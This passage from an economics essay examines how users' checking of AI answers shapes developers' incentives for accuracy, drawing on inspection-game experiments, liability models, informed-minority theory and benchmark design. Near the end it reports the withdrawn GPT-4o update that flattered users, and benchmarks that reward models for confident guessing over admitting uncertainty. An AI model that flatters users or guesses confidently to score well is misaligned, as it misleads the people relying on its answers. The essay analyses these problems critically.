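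Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are less strategic than the theory assumes. They doubt that people know their opponents' payoffs, let alone adjust their own behaviour to leave an opponent indifferent. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn slowly in such situations, so 30 rounds may not have been enough.

In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) later tested the other half of the paradox, that an inspector's incentives affect only the people she inspects. Giving inspectors stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but the inspectors also inspected more, which in theory they should not have. This is the closest laboratory parallel to making checks easier for AI users. The result is encouraging because, if users behave like these inspectors, easier checks will lead to more checking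 as well as fewer errors.

In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. A third experiment fits this pattern less well. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) paired employers with employees who could work or shirk, and kept the pairs together for many rounds. In the equilibrium of a single round, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. Employers actually inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time.

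Against an employee who shirks that rarely, an employer would have earned more in any one round by not inspecting (26.6 points on average instead of 20.8). She may have been inspecting to deter shirking in later rounds. Repetition also allows other equilibria. In one, the employer never inspects and the employee shirks only occasionally, and both return to the one-round equilibrium if either breaks the pattern. In the experiment, the employer could tell from her payoff what the employee had done, even without inspecting. A vendor and a long-standing customer could in principle reach a similar understanding, but the customer would need some way to notice that the vendor had broken it.

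When Nosenzo and colleagues let employers punish or reward employees after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% in either case. When employers could give a reward without inspecting first, it fell to 15%. Purely selfish employers would never pay for these punishments or rewards in a single round, so the single-round equilibrium predicts no change.

These experiments make me think that penalties would improve AI accuracy more than the mixed equilibrium implies, at least for a while. But most of the participants' mistakes were typical of individuals with little experience and little money at stake. An inspection in the Leipzig experiment cost about ten euro cents, according to Rauhut's slides. An AI company has data on thousands of customers and can work out how often they complain, so its behaviour may be closer to the theory than the participants' was.

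### What each side has to know

If preparers could see the vendor's effort before deciding whether to check, they would check only the returns on which the vendor had cut corners. Cutting corners would then cost the vendor $8 a return in penalties, compared with $3 for making the effort, so the vendor would make the effort every time. Preparers would never check, and the error rate would be 0.5%. De Chiara and colleagues' model gives a similar result when buyers can see the system's accuracy.

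The game also assumes that the two sides move simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making its own. A large firm might try to move first by announcing that it will check a fixed share of returns, and penalties would then discourage low effort in the usual way. Saig and colleagues point out that such a promise can be hard to enforce. Once the vendor is making the effort every time, the firm would save money by quietly skipping the checks. A single preparer can't usefully move first, because the vendor responds to its customers' average behavior, which she barely affects.

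Finally, each side must be right about the other's average behaviour. The vendor has to know roughly how often preparers check, which it might infer from complaints. The preparers have to know that the error rate is about 1%, which is harder. Suppose they believe the vendor always makes the effort when it never does. They don't check, so the 5% error rate costs them $50 a return, when checking would have cut their cost to $18. The vendor has no reason to change. This can last until the preparers learn the true error rate, but it is not an equilibrium, because they would then start checking.

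## When does less checking weaken the developer's incentive, and when does it strengthen it?

The vendor in the last example lost money only when a preparer caught an error. Developers can also lose money over errors that no user catches, for example if an injured client sues. Less checking weakens a developer's incentive to avoid errors if caught errors cost it more than uncaught ones, and strengthens that incentive if uncaught errors cost it more.

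Suppose users check a share *x* of outputs with catch rate *m*, so they catch a share *xm* of the errors. Each caught error costs the developer *D*, and each uncaught one costs it *H* on average. The average error then costs the developer

*xmD* + (1 − *xm*)*H*.

This formula is a simplified illustration, not a published result. As *x* rises, the cost changes at the rate *m*(*D* − *H*), so it rises if *D* is larger than *H* and falls if *H* is larger. *H* already accounts for the chance that the developer never pays. If an uncaught error does $3,000 of damage and the developer pays for one such error in ten, *H* is $300.

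The table shows what an average error costs the tax vendor, with the same $200 penalty and 80% catch rate as before.

| Returns checked | *H* = $50 | *H* = $200 | *H* = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $170 | $200 | $260 |
| 50% | $110 | $200 | $380 |
| 0% | $50 | $200 | $500 |

The vendor's extra effort costs $3 a return and prevents 4.5 errors in every 100 returns, so it pays if an error costs the vendor more than about $67. When *H* is $500, the effort pays however many returns the preparers check. The preparers then have no reason to check, and the error rate stays at 0.5%. When *H* is $50, the effort pays only if preparers check at least 14% of returns.

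A little liability can make things worse in this game. With no liability, preparers checked 42% of returns and 0.67% of returns had an uncaught error. With *H* at $50, they check only 14%, the error rate is still 1%, and uncaught errors rise to 0.89%. Once *H* passes $67, they fall to 0.5%. (As with the paradox of penalties, the rise depends on preparers all having the same threshold.)

If *D* is small and *H* is large, there can be two equilibria. Suppose *D* is $20 and *H* is $100. If nobody checks, an error costs the vendor $100, so it makes the effort, and the resulting error rate of 0.5% is too low to make checking worthwhile. If everyone checks, an error costs the vendor only $36, so it skips the effort, and the error rate of 5% makes checking worthwhile. Preparers are better off in the first equilibrium, where their expected cost is $5 a return instead of $18. The vendor prefers the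 second, where it spends $1.80 a return instead of $3.50 because its customers do the checking.

So a developer wants its users to check if *H* is larger than *D*, and not to check if it is smaller. De Chiara and colleagues note that some AI developers publish disclaimers urging users to verify the output. A developer worried about uncaught errors would do this, but the disclaimers may also reduce its legal responsibility, so they are weak evidence that *H* is larger than *D*.

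### A developer that pays only for uncaught errors

De Chiara and colleagues' model covers the case where *H* is larger than *D*. The values in their main chart, read as thousands of dollars, could describe a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or take it to trial. A trial earns her $4,000 more than settling, but in the 30% of cases that are bad, it costs the client $20,000 and the lawyer $4,000 in lost reputation. If she had to compensate the client and had no advice, she would settle, because her expected loss from a trial, 30% of $24,000 or $7,200, is more than the $4,000 she would gain.

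She can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The developer sets the price and can invest to improve the system beyond the baseline that freely available technology provides. She knows the baseline but can't see the investment, so she has to work out how much the developer would find it worthwhile to invest. If the AI recommends a trial, she can spend $200 to check whether the recommendation rests on a hallucination. Her check finds 80% of hallucinations, and if she finds one, she settles. If the AI recommends settling, she does so without checking.

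The model measures accuracy as *reliability*, the share of recommendations that rest on sound information and so are always right. The rest are hallucinations, which are random recommendations of trial or settlement and are right half the time. The error rate is therefore half the hallucination rate, so a system with 90% reliability has an error rate of 5%.

A caught hallucination costs the developer nothing, because the lawyer has already paid and the two deal only once. *D* is therefore zero in the simple formula. *H* depends on who is liable.

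When the lawyer is liable, *H* is zero too. She ignores the AI if its reliability is below about 14%, checks its recommendations for a trial between 14% and 89%, and follows them unchecked above 89%. Her choices are efficient because she bears all the costs. But the developer invests nothing, because buyers can't see an improvement.

When the developer is liable, *H* is the client's full $20,000 loss. The client suffers this loss if the case is a bad one, the AI hallucinates and the hallucination favours a trial. If *q* is the share of bad cases and *r* is reliability, the developer expects to pay *q*(1 − *r*)*H*/2 per case when the lawyer doesn't check. More reliability therefore saves the developer money at the rate *qH*/2, which is $30 per percentage point with these values. If the lawyer checks, she catches a share *m* of the hallucinations, and the rate falls to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, or $6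 per point.

The developer invests until another point of reliability would cost more than it saves. It invests much less when the lawyer checks, because her checking replaces some of the developer's effort.

If the developer were liable, though, she wouldn't check. With these values, her own expected loss from a trial would be only 30% of $4,000, or $1,200, far less than the $4,000 she would earn from it, so she would follow every recommendation to go to trial.

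### Which liability rule is better

The rule that makes the lawyer liable leads her to check sensibly, and the rule that makes the developer liable leads it to invest. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas at five baselines. Joint profit is the lawyer's and developer's combined gain after subtracting any compensation to the client and the costs of checking and investment.

| Baseline | Lawyer liable: does she check? | Clients harmed | Joint profit | Developer liable: reliability | Clients harmed | Joint profit |
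|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | doesn't use the AI | 0% | $0 | no sale | 0% | $0 |
| 30% | yes | 2.1% | $500 | 48% | 7.8% | $230 |
| 50% | yes | 1.5% | $1,120 | 63% | 5.5% | $990 |
| 70% | yes | 0.9% | $1,740 | 80% | 2.9% | $1,780 |
| 90% | no | 1.5% | $2,360 | 98% | 0.3% | $2,600 |

Joint profit is higher with the lawyer liable up to a baseline of about 65%, and higher with the developer liable above that. When the technology is poor, the lawyer's checks prevent more harm than the developer's investment would. As the technology improves, each check finds less, and above 89% she wouldn't check under either rule. Making her liable then has no advantage over making the developer liable, and the developer's investment is lost.

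De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that user liability can be better than developer liability only where it leads the user to check, and that developer liability is always better once the baseline is good enough. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

The ranking is based on joint profit, however, not the number of people harmed. At a baseline of 70%, making the developer liable is slightly more profitable but harms more than three times as many clients. In the model, a client who loses $20,000 and receives $20,000 in compensation is no worse off. That assumption may be reasonable for a lost lawsuit, but much less so for a botched operation, another of the paper's examples.

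The liability rule matters less for activities that are worth the risk even without advice. If fewer than one case in six were bad, the lawyer would go to trial without checking whenever the AI agreed, whoever was liable. Making the developer liable would then lead it to invest without reducing the lawyer's checking.

The lawyer and the developer could also share the liability. A larger share for the lawyer improves her checking but reduces the developer's investment, so the best split depends on whether the checking or the investment matters more.

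A developer can also raise *H* voluntarily. Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright infringement claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise attracts users and commits Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

### Paying the lawyer to check, or to pretend to

A third rule, *conditional liability*, would make the lawyer liable unless she checks, in which case the developer pays. This gives her a strong reason to check, but sometimes to shift liability to the developer rather than to catch errors.

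Suppose a court can tell whether she checked but not what she found. With the values in the table, she would pay $200 for a check at any reliability up to about 95%, and then go to trial even if she found a hallucination. The check would only change who pays the client. Above 95%, a check costs more than the liability it removes, so she stops checking and becomes liable again. The developer then has no reason to invest.

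Conditional liability works better if the lawyer must also show that her check found no problem, or if she cares enough about her reputation that she wouldn't act on a known hallucination. De Chiara and colleagues show that, in either case, at least one of the two alternatives does at least as well as making the lawyer liable outright. But courts would need evidence of how carefully she had read the AI's output, which could be hard and expensive to obtain.

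Making the lawyer liable is efficient if buyers can see how accurate the system is. At a baseline of 50%, reliability would rise to 64% and joint profit to about $1,330, compared with $1,120 under the better of the two simple rules.

### How better checking and better technology can backfire

Now suppose a bad trial costs the lawyer $20,000 in reputation instead of $4,000, and a check costs $500. (These two values are invented, and the rest are as before.) She then has her own reasons to check even when the developer is liable, as long as she expects reliability to be below about 61%.

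When a user gets better at checking, the AI can become less reliable. Suppose the baseline is 50% and the developer is liable. If the user's catch rate is only 50%, a $500 check isn't worthwhile for her, so the developer pays the full cost of its errors and raises reliability to 63%. If her catch rate is 80%, she checks, and the developer raises reliability only to 53%. The efficient level would be about 66%. Still, the share of clients harmed falls from 5.5% to 1.4%, and joint profit rises from about $110 to $790, because her checks catch most of the errors.

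In this example, reliability falls because the lawyer's willingness to check changes. The paper instead says that the developer compares its costs when the lawyer checks with its costs when she doesn't, and that better checking changes which is lower. But a liable developer's costs are always lower when she checks, because it could make the same investment either way and would pay for fewer errors.

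Better technology can do more damage. Keep the 80% catch rate and let the baseline rise from 58% to 60%.

| Baseline | Does she check? | Reliability | Clients harmed | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | yes | 60% | 1.2% | $1,060 |
| 60% | no | 72% | 4.2% | $700 |

At the lower baseline, the developer expects the user to check and raises reliability to just over 60%, where the user is still willing to do so. At the higher baseline, a developer who expected checks would raise reliability to 62%, where the user would no longer be willing to check. The user foresees this and doesn't check, so the developer bears the full loss from the AI's errors and raises reliability to 72%. This increase in reliability is too small to make up for the lost checks.

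The developer would earn more if it could credibly promise to leave reliability at 60%, because the user would then keep checking, which would cut the developer's liability. But nobody can see whether the developer keeps that promise, and once the user was checking, it would gain by investing a little more in reliability.

The best liability rule now changes twice as the baseline improves. Developer liability is better at 58%, lawyer liability is better from about 59% to 73%, and developer liability is better again above that. A legislature could hardly keep changing the rule to match, especially since the turning points would differ by profession.

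Users with more to lose may stop using the AI instead of checking it more. The lawyer may do this if her reputation matters a great deal to her and checks are too weak to reassure her. The developer then has no one to sell to and no reason to improve the AI. De Chiara and colleagues find that a greater concern for reputation can lower accuracy in this way even when investment would still be worthwhile.

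### When users can see the system improve

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the lawyer can't respond to an improvement she can't see. If users can see an improvement, they check less, and a developer has to account for this before investing.

The earlier model of partial checking shows how much it can matter which errors the developer pays for. In that model, users caught 75% of errors when the error rate was 3%, 50% at 2% and 25% at 1%. The table gives the developer's expected cost per task, first if it pays $500 for each uncaught error and nothing for caught ones, and then if it pays $500 for each caught error and nothing for uncaught ones.

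| Error rate | Pays for uncaught errors | Pays for caught errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.75 | $11.25 |
| 2% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1% | $3.75 | $1.25 |

A developer that pays for uncaught errors loses money by cutting its AI's error rate from 3% to 2%, because users check so much less that more errors get through. If users had kept catching 75% of errors, the developer's cost would have fallen to $2.50. A developer that pays for caught errors benefits from the reduced checking, because the AI makes fewer errors and users also catch a smaller share of them. Its cost falls by $6.25, compared with $3.75 if users had kept up their checking.

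So visible accuracy partly reverses the simple criterion. When *H* is above *D*, low checking gives the developer a strong reason to avoid errors, but the prospect that users will check even less as accuracy rises weakens that reason. When *D* is above *H*, the prospect of less checking gives the developer a reason to improve. These figures leave out the price, which would normally rise with visible accuracy.

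*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) includes the price in its model. For example, an AI might predict whether a patient has a disease, and a doctor can make an effort to find out whether the patient would benefit from a risky treatment. If she finds that the treatment would do no good, she withholds it, which also prevents harm when the prediction is wrong, even though she hasn't checked the prediction itself. She makes less effort when the AI is more accurate.

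Greater accuracy then affects a liable manufacturer in three ways. The manufacturer can charge more, it pays for fewer wrong predictions, and it pays for a larger share of the wrong predictions that remain, because the doctor is less careful. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the first two effects outweigh the third, which rules out the kind of loss in the table. Even so, the third effect pushes accuracy below the efficient level.

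If the doctor is fully liable, the third effect disappears. She then makes the efficient effort, and the manufacturer chooses the efficient accuracy, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model with visible accuracy. Both results depend on the user knowing the AI's accuracy when she buys it.

Obidzinski and Oytana also study a doctor who overrates the AI and makes too little effort. The manufacturer may invest too much or too little, depending on how she perceives improvements in accuracy. If accuracy rises by one point and she thinks it rose by two, she will pay too much for the gain and the manufacturer will overinvest. If she notices only half a point, the manufacturer will underinvest.

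Moving some liability to the manufacturer can help whether the manufacturer is overinvesting or underinvesting, but not reliably. When it is overinvesting, the move lowers accuracy, which may lead the doctor to put in more effort. When it is underinvesting, the move could raise or lower accuracy.

The doctor's mistake also tends to matter more with a very accurate AI. If she overestimates accuracy by one percentage point, she underestimates the error rate by a twentieth when true accuracy is 80%, but by half when it is 98%. Users of very accurate systems could therefore be nearly right about accuracy and still badly misjudge how much their own effort is worth.

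### Employers who prefer a less reliable AI

Even an employer that bears the losses from bad decisions may prefer a less reliable AI, because the worker then puts in more effort. A worked example in Athey and colleagues' model shows how large this effect can be.

The AI has the final say and succeeds with probability *E*. The chance that the worker finds a project is 1 − *E*, and the employer uses his project only when the AI fails. It is worth a fraction *α* of the best project to the employer. If the best project is worth $100, the employer expects

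100[*E* + *α*(1 − *E*)²].

Suppose *α* is 0.9. The employer expects $90 with no AI, about $78 with an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, and $72 with one that succeeds 44% of the time. Above 44%, the expected amount rises as the AI improves, but it doesn't get back to $90 until the AI succeeds 89% of the time. If the worker has the final say instead, the employer wants an AI only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time.

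This case generously assumes that the worker always finds a good project when he works alone. Athey and colleagues show that the employer always gains from a better AI if the worker's interests differ enough from the employer's, or if his effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality. In the worked case with the AI in charge, a better AI always helps when *α* is 0.5 or less.

An *unreliable AI* is one that an employer deliberately keeps below what is technically possible. An employer can also use an *antagonistic AI*, whose choices the worker particularly dislikes, so that the worker tries harder to have an alternative ready. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives Athey's example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An unbiased AI would annoy these managers, so they would read every application in order to argue for the candidates they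 prefer. But if the managers also make the final decision, they may work harder while their hiring stays just as biased.

There is little evidence that deliberately keeping an AI less reliable would work. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on each application but made about as many right decisions as those with the better one. An employer who chose the less reliable AI would give up accuracy without knowing whether workers would put in more effort.

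The strategy also requires the worker to know how unreliable the AI is, which he can learn from his employer or by using it. The developer in De Chiara and colleagues' model would sometimes like to use the same strategy and hold its system at 60%, but its customers cannot confirm that it has done so.

Employers like this would also weaken an outside developer's incentive, even if they knew exactly how accurate its system was. With *α* at 0.9, the employer would pay nothing to raise the AI's success rate from 20% to 40%, because it would lose about $5 per project. A developer whose system was at 20% would have to improve it much more before the employer would pay anything.

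## What are developers rewarded for when most users do not check?

When few users check, developers gain most from qualities that customers notice without checking, such as speed, a low price and convincing prose. A minority of careful customers can still make accuracy profitable, but only if there are enough of them and the developer can't offer them a separate product. Some training and testing methods also favour answers that merely look right. However, no well-known study shows a developer putting less effort into accuracy because its users checked less.

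### Why each user checks too little

A user who checks an AI system's answers helps other users as well as herself, because each error she reports gives the developer a reason to improve the system. She does all the work of checking but gets only a tiny part of this wider benefit, so she would rather leave the checking to others, which economists call *free-riding*.

In the tax example, preparers check about 42% of returns in equilibrium, the error rate is 1%, and each return costs a preparer $10 on average. If they all agreed to check slightly more, the vendor would make the effort on every return, the error rate would fall to 0.5%, and each preparer's cost would fall to about $6.67. But a preparer who stopped checking would pay only $5, because 0.5% is below her threshold of 1%. A vendor with thousands of customers wouldn't notice. Every preparer has the same incentive to stop, so the agreement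 probably wouldn't last.

Less is at stake when users can adjust how much they check. In the earlier model of partial checking, with a $200 penalty, users catch 25% of errors and the error rate settles at 1%. If they all caught about 37%, the error rate would fall to 0.82% and each user's cost would fall from $8.75 to $7.92. If only one user made the extra effort, that user's cost would rise to $9.06.

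Shoppers face the same problem when comparing prices takes effort. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) reviews models in which buyers can make an effort to find out which seller is cheapest. Sellers would all charge the same low price if every buyer compared, and the same high price if none did, so in either case no buyer would gain by comparing. When only some buyers compare, too few do, because the rest free-ride on them.

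Protecting buyers who don't compare prices can backfire. In one of Armstrong's examples, with the dollar amounts scaled up, two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make and is worth $100 to each buyer, and comparing their prices costs $5. About 95% of buyers compare, and each buyer spends about $10 in total. If the government caps the price at $25, buyers have so little to gain from comparing that they all stop, and both sellers charge $25. A limit on how inaccurate an AI system can be might likewise give customers less reason to compare systems.

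### Can a few careful customers protect the rest?

Many people who never compare prices still pay reasonable ones, because sellers are competing for the customers who do. This is the *informed-minority* argument.

An early version appears in Stiglitz and Salop's *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977). As summarised in Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980), informed customers know every price and always go to a cheap store, while uninformed customers pick a store at random. The market can settle with some stores charging the competitive price and others charging more, so uninformed customers get a good deal only if they happen to pick a cheap store.

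Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, applied the argument to consumer law. They thought regulators should ask whether enough consumers compared offers to make firms compete for them, not whether a typical consumer was well informed. Their argument assumes that firms can't cheaply tell careful customers from the rest and that both groups want similar things.

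Schwartz and Wilde give the example of a clothes dryer that costs a store $200, sells for $400 in a competitive market and is worth at most $500 to a buyer. A store that charges $500 makes $300 on each sale instead of $200, but it loses every customer who compares prices. If a third of customers compare, the higher price earns no more profit than the lower one. They cite surveys in which at least 35% of people buying such items visited two or more stores, so they expected this market to be competitive.

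The same reasoning applies to a developer's hidden effort. Suppose the tax vendor earns $10 on a return after paying $3 for effort, so it would earn $13 by skipping the effort. Skipping it would no longer raise the vendor's profit once 3/13 of customers, or about 23%, could tell and would leave. If the vendor earned $30 a return after paying for effort, about 9% would be enough. This calculation adapts the dryer example and is not a published result. A small minority can therefore protect everyone if each customer is very profitable and accuracy is cheap to provide.

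But a small minority doesn't always help much. The table applies Varian's model, as Armstrong presents it, to the two sellers whose product is worth $100 and costs nothing to make.

| Buyers who compare | Average price paid by the others | Average price paid by those who compare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 | $87 |
| 50% | $55 | $45 |
| 90% | $16 | $9 |

If one buyer in ten compares, the others save only about $10. In the dryer market, it was enough for a third of buyers to compare because a store could raise its price by at most a quarter before losing every customer. Sellers in this example, by contrast, can charge $100 for something that costs them nothing, so they have much more to gain from buyers who don't compare.

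The protection disappears if sellers can treat the two groups differently. Armstrong describes a version of Varian's model in which sellers charge separate prices to people who buy through a comparison site and people who walk into a shop. The first group pays only what the product costs to make, and the second pays the monopoly price. In 1979, Schwartz and Wilde could reasonably assume that sorting customers this way was too expensive. An AI developer could do it more easily because it can see which users open the cited sources or send corrections. It could quietly give everyone else a cheaper model, though this practice has not been documented.

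Informed buyers can even make things worse for others. In another of Armstrong's models, each product suits only some buyers, and buyers can pay to learn which ones suit them. Buyers who learn this are less willing to switch to a cheaper seller, so sellers raise prices. In his example, each buyer gains individually by finding out, but when all of them do, they end up worse off than if none had.

### Do enough customers look?

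Few customers read the terms of the software they buy. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening a licence takes one click, so the obstacle seems to be the effort of reading and understanding it.

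If a seller makes $10 on each sale, a minority that small would give it reason to keep only terms that cost it a cent or two per customer. In a 2009 version of the study, Bakos and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on the informed-minority argument in a market where theorists and courts had relied on it.

Reading is also not enough if it doesn't affect what people buy. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012) found that displaying a software licence more prominently hardly increased readership. People who did read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were more one-sided.

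People check AI answers much more often than they check software licences. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants clicked the search link for 36% of the statements. A wrong answer can also hurt a user within days, whereas most people never get into a dispute over a software licence.

Checking an AI answer shows whether that answer is right but very little about how often the system is wrong, whereas one careful reading of a licence reveals all its terms, which are the same for every customer. A lawyer who finds one false citation in a month doesn't know whether a rival tool would have given her none or three. To put pressure on the developer, she has to find the error, blame the tool for it and believe that a better one is available.

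### When one bad answer loses a customer

Users don't need to check or compare if they will notice errors anyway. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes model firms that buy answers from the makers of large AI models, verify them and resell them. In their model, a customer who receives a hallucination notices it and leaves for good. The reseller verifies its answers because it would otherwise lose all future income from that customer.

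In the paper's numerical example, with its units read as dollars, a reseller pays 5 cents for an answer, and a fifth of these answers are hallucinations. If it spends another 12.5 cents on verification, the hallucination rate falls to about 10%. Customers can't see whether the reseller verifies, so they have to pay enough that their future business is worth more to it than saving the 12.5 cents.

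If the reseller values a dollar in the next period at 95 cents today, the price has to be at least 36 cents, which leaves a profit of 19 cents an answer. If it values that dollar at only 75 cents, the price has to be 71 cents. If it doesn't care about future income at all, no price will get it to verify anything.

Resellers give every customer the same service, and they put more effort into it when a larger share of customers has a lot at stake. In the example, high-stakes customers gain $3 from a right answer and lose $10 from a hallucination. At the 36-cent price, verification leaves them about $1 better off per answer than buying unverified answers at 5 cents. Low-stakes customers gain $1 or lose $1.50, and verification leaves them about 6 cents worse off per answer, although in the model they also benefit because the relationship lasts longer. Once high-stakes customers make up more than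 about 26% of the total, resellers also switch to a more expensive AI model with a hallucination rate of 13% before verification.

Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that AI services in fields such as law and medicine will be more carefully verified and more expensive. They don't test this prediction with data, and it is doubtful for law because false citations often go unnoticed.

The table adds hidden errors to their example, with the reseller valuing the next period's dollar at 95 cents. It gives the price that would keep the reseller spending 12.5 cents on verification if customers noticed only some of the hallucinations. (This extension is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

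| Hallucinations that customers notice | Price needed | Reseller's profit per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.36 | $0.19 |
| 25% | $0.56 | $0.38 |
| 5% | $1.61 | $1.43 |

When customers notice fewer hallucinations, the reseller risks less by skipping verification, so each customer must be worth more to it to make verification worthwhile. If verified answers cost $1.61, even high-stakes customers would be better off buying unverified ones for 5 cents. The reseller could still do less verification for them at a lower price. The prospect of repeat business therefore motivates much less effort when users neither check answers nor happen to notice errors.

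### Competing on what buyers can see

Customers can judge an AI system's price and speed within minutes, but often not its reliability. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two AI firms that each choose between a fast, cheap system and a slower, more reliable one. In the model, everyone notices the delay, but only some users can recognise the gain in reliability when they buy.

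Suppose, with invented values and no option of paying for certification, that reliability is worth $10 to each user, the delay costs her $2, and the reliable system costs the firm $1 more per user to run. If 30% of users recognise the gain, the average buyer would pay only $1 more for the reliable system, because 30% of $10 is $3 and the delay takes away $2. That just covers the extra running cost, so no firm would spend money developing it.

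If 40% of users recognise the gain, a firm would spend up to about 34 cents per user in the market on development, compared with $2.61 if everyone recognises it. The limit also depends on how strongly users prefer one firm for other reasons, a preference worth up to $10 to a user here. But when 40% recognise the gain, society would benefit from having one reliable provider even if development cost as much as $3.61 per user. If the cost is between 34 cents and $3.61, both firms sell the less reliable system even though a better one would be worth having. Zhang and colleagues call this a *quality trap*.

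The paper argues that more competition may not help, because firms may compete even harder on speed and price. Its model leaves out learning over time, on the grounds that reputations form slowly when users can't tell whether an answer was right. That is plausible for legal advice but less so for code, which often fails visibly.

A developer may have little reason to reduce some errors even when customers know every error rate. In *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025), Kumar models two firms with different strengths. For example, one firm's recruitment software might rarely reject a strong candidate, so a large company that fears missing talent would prefer it. The other firm's software might rarely recommend a weak candidate, so it would be preferred by a small laboratory where a bad hire would do serious harm.

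Suppose the first firm's software wrongly rejects 5% of strong candidates and wrongly recommends 20% of weak ones, while its rival's error rate is 10% for both. The figures below use Kumar's formulas and assume that a customer who cares about only one kind of mistake loses $1,000 times that error rate.

| First firm's software | Its price | Its share of customers | Revenue per customer in the market |
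|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $67 | 44% | $30 |
| Wrong recommendations fall to 17% | $57 | 47% | $27 |
| Wrong rejections fall to 2% | $87 | 48% | $42 |

If the first firm reduces its weakness, it gains customers but loses revenue, because the two products become more alike and the firms have to compete harder on price. If the firm builds on its strength instead, it can charge more. Kumar concludes that each firm should invest only in reducing the kind of error it already makes less often than its rival. This raises prices and leaves customers worse off overall, even though the software makes fewer mistakes.

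Publishing error rates would help in Zhang and colleagues' model only as far as users understood them, and it would change nothing in Kumar's model, where customers already know the rates. But Kumar's result depends on customers caring about different errors and all having to buy from one of only two firms.

### What developers train and test for

Developers also learn about quality from users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests and early user reactions looked good.

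A user who rates an answer without checking it is mostly rating how it looks. In a hypothetical example, users reject any answer in which they catch an error, and otherwise approve of 80% of confident answers and 75% of cautious ones. If 10% of the confident answers and 2% of the cautious ones are wrong, users have to catch more than about 77% of errors before the cautious style gets better ratings. Below that level, training on the ratings would favor the confident style and make the system less accurate. Less checking could therefore lower accuracy even if the developer spent as much as before and cared as much about errors.

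The GPT-4o episode shows that user approval can mislead a developer, but it doesn't show that a fall in checking caused the problem. Users could recognise the flattery without looking anything up, and their complaints helped get the update withdrawn. A small rise in false citations would probably have attracted less attention.

Developers also compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's Adam Kalai and Ofir Nachum and their colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing. A right answer usually scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Even a guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

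One proposal is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. A guess that is 50% likely to be right loses one point on average.

OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its smaller models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half of them. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older model first. OpenAI released the newer model anyway, so such rankings evidently don't determine everything a developer does.

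More checking wouldn't solve this problem, because a benchmark already catches every error but scores it no lower than an answer of "I don't know." The earlier models of checking similarly require that developers lose something when users catch an error.

### Customers that test before they buy

Among AI users, large business customers are the most likely to be the informed minority. A bank or a law firm can test several systems on its own questions, and a developer would notice losing a multimillion-dollar contract. Businesses often require vendor audits or certification before they buy, according to Zhang and colleagues, though they don't measure how often this happens or whether it makes developers invest more.

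Testing gets more expensive as systems improve. Suppose a tax firm wants to tell a system with a 1% error rate from one with a 2% error rate. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), it needs to check about 2,300 returns from each. At $8 a check, that costs about $37,000. To tell 0.1% from 0.2%, it needs to check about 23,500 returns from each, which costs about $376,000.

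If the firm prepares 100,000 returns a year and loses $1,000 for each error, choosing the better system saves it $1 million a year in the first case, so the test is clearly worthwhile. In the second case, it saves $100,000 a year, and the firm would need almost four years to recover the cost of the test. Both systems would probably be out of date by then. A firm can test more cheaply if it has old returns whose correct answers it already knows. Even so, as error rates fall, fewer customers will find it worthwhile to work out which developer's system is more accurate.

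Tests by business customers can protect ordinary users when both groups use the same model, because an improvement made to win a bank's contract also helps the public. But if the developer offers the public a cheaper model, the bank's tests may reveal nothing about it. Businesses also test for their own purposes, so a bank's tests may do little to improve the medical answers that the same model gives to patients.

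### Has accuracy fallen as users check less?

Most available measurements show AI systems becoming more accurate, though not steadily. GPT-5.6 Sol made about half as many errors as GPT-4o on Agarwal and colleagues' statements, though some of that improvement may come from its web access. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that in its own tests, 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for its earlier model o3.

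The legal citations that Liu and colleagues checked are an exception, since GPT-5.1 produced a larger share of false ones than the best version of the older GPT-4o. The study gives no evidence that OpenAI put less effort into citations because lawyers had stopped checking them. OpenAI may have been concentrating on other tasks, or GPT-5.1 may have attempted more obscure citations.

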